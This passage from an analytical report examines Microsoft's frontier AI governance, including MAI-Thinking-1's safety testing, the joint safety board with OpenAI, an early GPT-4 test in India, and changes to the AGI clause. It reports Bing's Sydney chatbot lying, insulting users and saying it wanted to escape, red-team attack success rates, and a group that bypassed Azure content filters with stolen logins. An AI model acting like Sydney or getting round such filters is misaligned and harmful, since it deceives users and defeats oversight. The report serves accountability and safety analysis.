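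Microsoft does not appear to have published a deeper assessment of MAI-Thinking-1 or any risk scores for it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, the short document that comes with the model, refers readers to a technical paper for safety. Microsoft's later catalog entry, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), has no scores either, but it refers to a numbered section that it does not contain, so a longer card may exist. Microsoft also states in the entry that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous use on untrusted material without human oversight or similar controls.

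*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical paper, describes a serious testing program but places structured dangerous-capability evaluations "out of scope for this release." Red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten turns long, to try to get the model to break its rules. Microsoft used what they found to retrain it, and attacks in the highest-priority categories became about 22% less successful. The company's AI Red Team and outside vendors did further testing, including on cyber misuse.

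The omission matters because the two kinds of test measure different things. Red teamers mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the model could help someone who got past its refusals, which is what Microsoft's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on. Refusals do fail, and in Microsoft's own tests about 27% of the most adaptive attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 succeeded, roughly the same rate as for Anthropic's models.

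Even so, Microsoft may not have broken its rules, because the model could be too small for them to apply. A common estimate of training compute is six FLOP per active parameter (a learned number the model uses at each step) per token (a piece of text). MAI-Thinking-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 33.55 trillion tokens, which gives about 7×10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold of 10^25. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards. That stage would have to add more than 40% to reach the threshold.

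The most likely explanation is that Microsoft considered the model outside the framework. The 2025 version would have made the model harder to exclude, because the first tests also applied to any model that Microsoft was optimizing for frontier capabilities. Microsoft advertises the model as the most cost-efficient "frontier-class model in its tier" on Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*.

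Microsoft can do this kind of testing when it chooses. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a much smaller model that finds and fixes software flaws, describes tests on "leading indicators of cyber capability," including generating malware and developing complete exploits. An independent third party assessed the model and reported no critical-severity findings, and Microsoft limited access to approved customers. This is close to what the framework calls for, although the card gives no score from low to critical.

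A larger model will be harder to exclude. *微软AI负责人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, which has 80 billion active parameters, in October 2026. Both that article and Ehsan's *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (2026) report that Suleyman told staff it was better than a comparable OpenAI model and took a quarter of the computing power. If Microsoft trained it on as many tokens as MAI-Thinking-1, the total would be about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold. Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification, and a release built on MAI-Base-2 would be a much better test of that promise.

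## Whether the safeguards held in the OpenAI partnership

Microsoft wrote its frontier rules mainly for the models it trains itself, but it built Bing's chatbot and its first Copilots on OpenAI's models. The two companies had already set up the Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's frontier models before release. The best-documented test of the board came in late 2022, when Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India.

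### How the joint board was meant to work

In October 2023, ahead of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft sent the British government an account of its safety policies. Microsoft (2023) said it had agreed with OpenAI on capability thresholds for frontier models. If a model crosses a threshold, the two companies review it jointly before its first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably includes building it into a product.

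Staff prepare a file for the board on how the companies identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The file covers adversarial testing and, "as appropriate," evaluations by third parties. The review also includes "capability discovery," or finding out what the model can do. Microsoft alone then runs a second review, of the finished product with its filters and other safeguards in place.

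The companies set up these processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them, and by October 2023 had used them on several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft deserves credit for starting early, since few AI developers had anything similar in 2021.

Neither company has published the thresholds, a list of the board's members or its voting rules, so it is unclear whether one company can block a release that the other wants. OpenAI came closest to describing the board's power when it told a group of senators in a July 2024 letter that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold." That suggests a real power of approval, more than the "review" that Microsoft described. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, quoted the line in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the threshold was, who could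 veto a release and when someone could overrule a veto, but the public still has no answers.

It is also uncertain whether the joint board still operates in 2026. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board of directors oversees the decisions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes the company's release process as a review by its own responsible AI experts. Neither description includes the joint board. The companies may have let it lapse, or it may continue under a confidential contract.

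### The India test

The Bing team has said that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Later that year, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

The public learned of this in June 2024 from a New York Times article by Kevin Roose on OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness. One of them, former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told the Times that the safety board found out about the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the technology more widely.

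OpenAI's board of directors, a different body, seems to have learned of the breach by chance. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage, including a remark by Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored."

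It is unclear who knew about the test beforehand. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam, summarizing the New Yorker's findings, reported that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from less senior staff, or if "leadership" means the directors. Altman probably knew by the time of the briefing, since the New Yorker treats his silence as an omission rather than ignorance. Nobody has established publicly which Microsoft executive approved the test.

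Microsoft's public account changed over time:

- **February 2023:** Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months before its launch. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models." This may well be true of the first tests, but it left out the more recent one.
- **October 2023:** In the submission to the British government, Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through joint review. The passage does not mention that an early version had reached users first.
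- **June 2024:** Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4. Shaw added that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology, in early 2023.
- **By August 8, 2024:** Microsoft had reversed itself. In their letter of that date, Warren and Trahan refer to "Microsoft's admission" that it used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval.

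Madhyamam dates the confirmation to after the New Yorker article, but this must be wrong, because the lawmakers' letter predates the article by twenty months. Microsoft therefore confirmed the test within about two months of denying it. A spokesman may not have known about the test, so the false denial doesn't prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. But such ignorance would also be a bad sign, because it would mean that Microsoft could not readily tell which model it had tested on the public eighteen months earlier.

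Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021, so some form of joint review existed in late 2022. But Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" suggests that the board may not yet have had its later name or powers. If its rules were still informal, the Bing team might have had a better excuse for not following them.

### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. According to a TechYes article about the report, OpenAI warned that a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 could give inaccurate and unpredictable answers, and that reducing such answers might take time.

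The warning was accurate. Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult them, lie, sulk and claim to identify its enemies. It told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations, and restoring long ones took months of work.

Microsoft defended the launch by arguing that some faults appear only when people use a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president who led consumer marketing, told Axios that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab: "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes this approach and argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

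Microsoft had also tested the product before releasing it. In the British submission, Microsoft describes extensive red teaming of the model with OpenAI, followed by several rounds on the Bing application by a mixed team of experts. Other testers used the application as ordinary people would, to look for unintended harm. Microsoft released the product in stages so that it could fix problems before they reached more people, and it linked answers to their sources so that users would be less likely to trust fabricated claims.

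Mehdi has a point that a staged release is a reasonable way to learn about a new kind of product, but his argument depends on the company acting on what it learns. Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with people in India, and Semafor found that some of them had reported problems. The February launch came during the same push for speed that preceded the layoff of the ethics and society team.

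The rude chatbot did modest harm. It embarrassed Microsoft and upset some users, but it did not help anyone build a weapon. The episode matters for frontier risk because Microsoft went ahead against the advice of the people who built the model, and it could do the same with a more dangerous one.

### A lapse or a failure

People who accept Microsoft's account can see these events as a lapse in a good system. The companies had voluntarily created a joint review. One team ran a test before clearance, and GPT-4 went through review before its general release. Oversight has since become more formal. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that its safety committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a launch. Microsoft also expanded its own reviews.

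Critics can answer that the board existed to prevent this kind of early release, and that it failed the first time its review would have delayed a Microsoft launch. Microsoft did not wait for the board's approval before the release in India. It then launched in February against OpenAI's advice, and no public account mentions any consequence for the people who skipped the review.

OpenAI's conduct gives the critics some support. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports on a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that was played in court in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Murati said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Futurism does not name the board, but it may have been the joint board. If so, pressure to get around its review came from both companies.

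The evidence doesn't fully support either reading. The later reforms mostly created or strengthened separate bodies inside each company, and nobody has shown that they would stop a Microsoft product team from testing a model early. The critics assume that a pending review was delaying the India test, but the Bing team may never have asked for one. We also don't know that this was the first time the board caused a delay, since it had been reviewing models since 2021 and may have held up others without publicity.

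A few documents could settle most of this. The text of the thresholds would show whether a limited test counted as a deployment. Dated correspondence would show whether Microsoft's managers knew they needed approval and whether the board had asked them to wait. If they knew and went ahead, it would be very hard to call the episode a lapse. But a single confirmed case after 2022 in which the board delayed a launch Microsoft wanted would be strong evidence that the companies had fixed the problem.

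The public evidence fits the critics' reading of 2022 and early 2023 better. OpenAI reportedly advised caution twice within a few months, and Microsoft went ahead both times. It is much less clear how the partnership would handle a similar dispute now.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

The companies' contract once contained a much blunter safeguard. Microsoft's license covered only technology that predated AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI, so it could in principle have kept the most powerful systems from Microsoft.

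The AGI clause was always a weaker safeguard than it looked. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That target has little to do with how dangerous a system is. The clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist.

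Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, also gave it power over the "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter. Under that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, had made keeping the clause the top safety demand in the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew. In the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei recalls that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." Altman at first denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud. The companies' summaries of their later agreements do not say whether the veto survives.

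Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the main terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company, and amended them again in April 2026. Their joint announcements give these changes:

| Question | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI's board of directors | An independent expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration | No change announced |
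| How long may Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products? | Only before AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Through 2032, but no longer exclusively |
| How long may it use OpenAI's confidential research methods? | Only before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| May Microsoft pursue AGI itself? | No, and the contract capped the size of its models | Yes, alone or with others; compute limits apply if it uses OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI | No change announced |
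| How long does OpenAI share revenue with Microsoft? | Only before AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |

The expert panel is an improvement in one respect, because neither company can now settle the question alone in its own interest. But the panel's job is to verify that OpenAI has reached a milestone, and a system could meet that milestone and still be unsafe to release. The companies have not named the panel's members or explained how they will choose them.

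The panel's decision also matters much less than it would have in 2025. It no longer ends Microsoft's right to use the models, and since April 2026 it no longer affects the revenue share. Its main remaining effect seems to be on Microsoft's access to research methods.

The AGI clause is therefore mostly gone as a safeguard. Microsoft can use OpenAI's post-AGI models for years, subject to guardrails that neither company has publicly defined. The announcement doesn't specify who would judge whether the guardrails are adequate or what would happen if the companies disagreed, which is a serious omission after the India test.

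The end of the limits on Microsoft's own work has mixed effects. Microsoft can now develop its own large general-purpose models, of which MAI-Thinking-1 is an early example. It can test these models from the first stage of training and examine how they work without another company's permission. But the new contract also allows one of the world's richest companies to join the race to build AGI, which the old contract prevented.

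### Which review covers an unmodified OpenAI model

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to other businesses through its cloud platform, often unmodified. Its Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers its own models and substantially fine-tuned ones, so an unmodified OpenAI model seems to fall outside the framework's main tests, even if it is more capable than anything Microsoft has built.

Microsoft does review these models in other ways. In 2024 its AI Red Team, which works independently of the product groups, carried out 67 operations. According to Microsoft, these covered "every flagship model" added to Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. The company also lists the flagship models among the releases that went through its pre-deployment review.

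The applicable review depends on what Microsoft does with the model:

| What Microsoft does | Review that applies |
|---|---|
| Sells an OpenAI model unchanged | Red teaming and pre-deployment review of flagship models, as practiced in 2024; OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Builds the model into its own product, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Review of the product, plus a Sensitive Uses review if the product meets one of the three conditions |
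| Fine-tunes the model substantially | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Gives employees or outside users another company's finished application | Deployer Chapter of the Responsible AI Standard |

In the first case, Microsoft has not explained what result would lead it to refuse a model. It also doesn't define "flagship", so a smaller OpenAI model with an unusual skill might get less attention. Red teaming doesn't necessarily produce a risk score that Microsoft could compare with a fixed limit. The firmest published limits on these models are OpenAI's. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and its leadership makes that decision.

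Microsoft was open about this division of labor in 2023, when it told the British government that officials should read its submission together with OpenAI's for a full account of the practices behind OpenAI's frontier models. The arrangement is sensible up to a point, because the developer knows the model best and there is little value in running every test twice. Most Microsoft teams could not have run the deepest tests at the time anyway because, according to an agency story in Lokmat Times, only a select few could see the models' code and weights.

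But a seller that relies on its supplier's tests also inherits the supplier's mistakes, and Microsoft has strong commercial reasons to offer a new OpenAI model quickly. The joint board could have reduced this risk by giving Microsoft a formal say before release. If the board no longer operates, Microsoft's own check on an unmodified model depends mostly on the red team and the pre-deployment reviewers.

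The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard may have closed part of the gap. Its rules for platform services extend to platforms that integrate other companies' models, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). But Microsoft hasn't published the standard's text, so outsiders can't tell whether those rules require tests for dangerous capabilities.

Microsoft filters prompts and responses in Azure OpenAI Service, and only approved customers can fully reconfigure the filters. These controls can fail too. In a complaint unsealed in January 2025, Microsoft described an international group that collected customers' exposed login details from public websites and used them to break into accounts with generative AI services. The group altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft revoked the group's access, added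 countermeasures and seized a website central to the operation.
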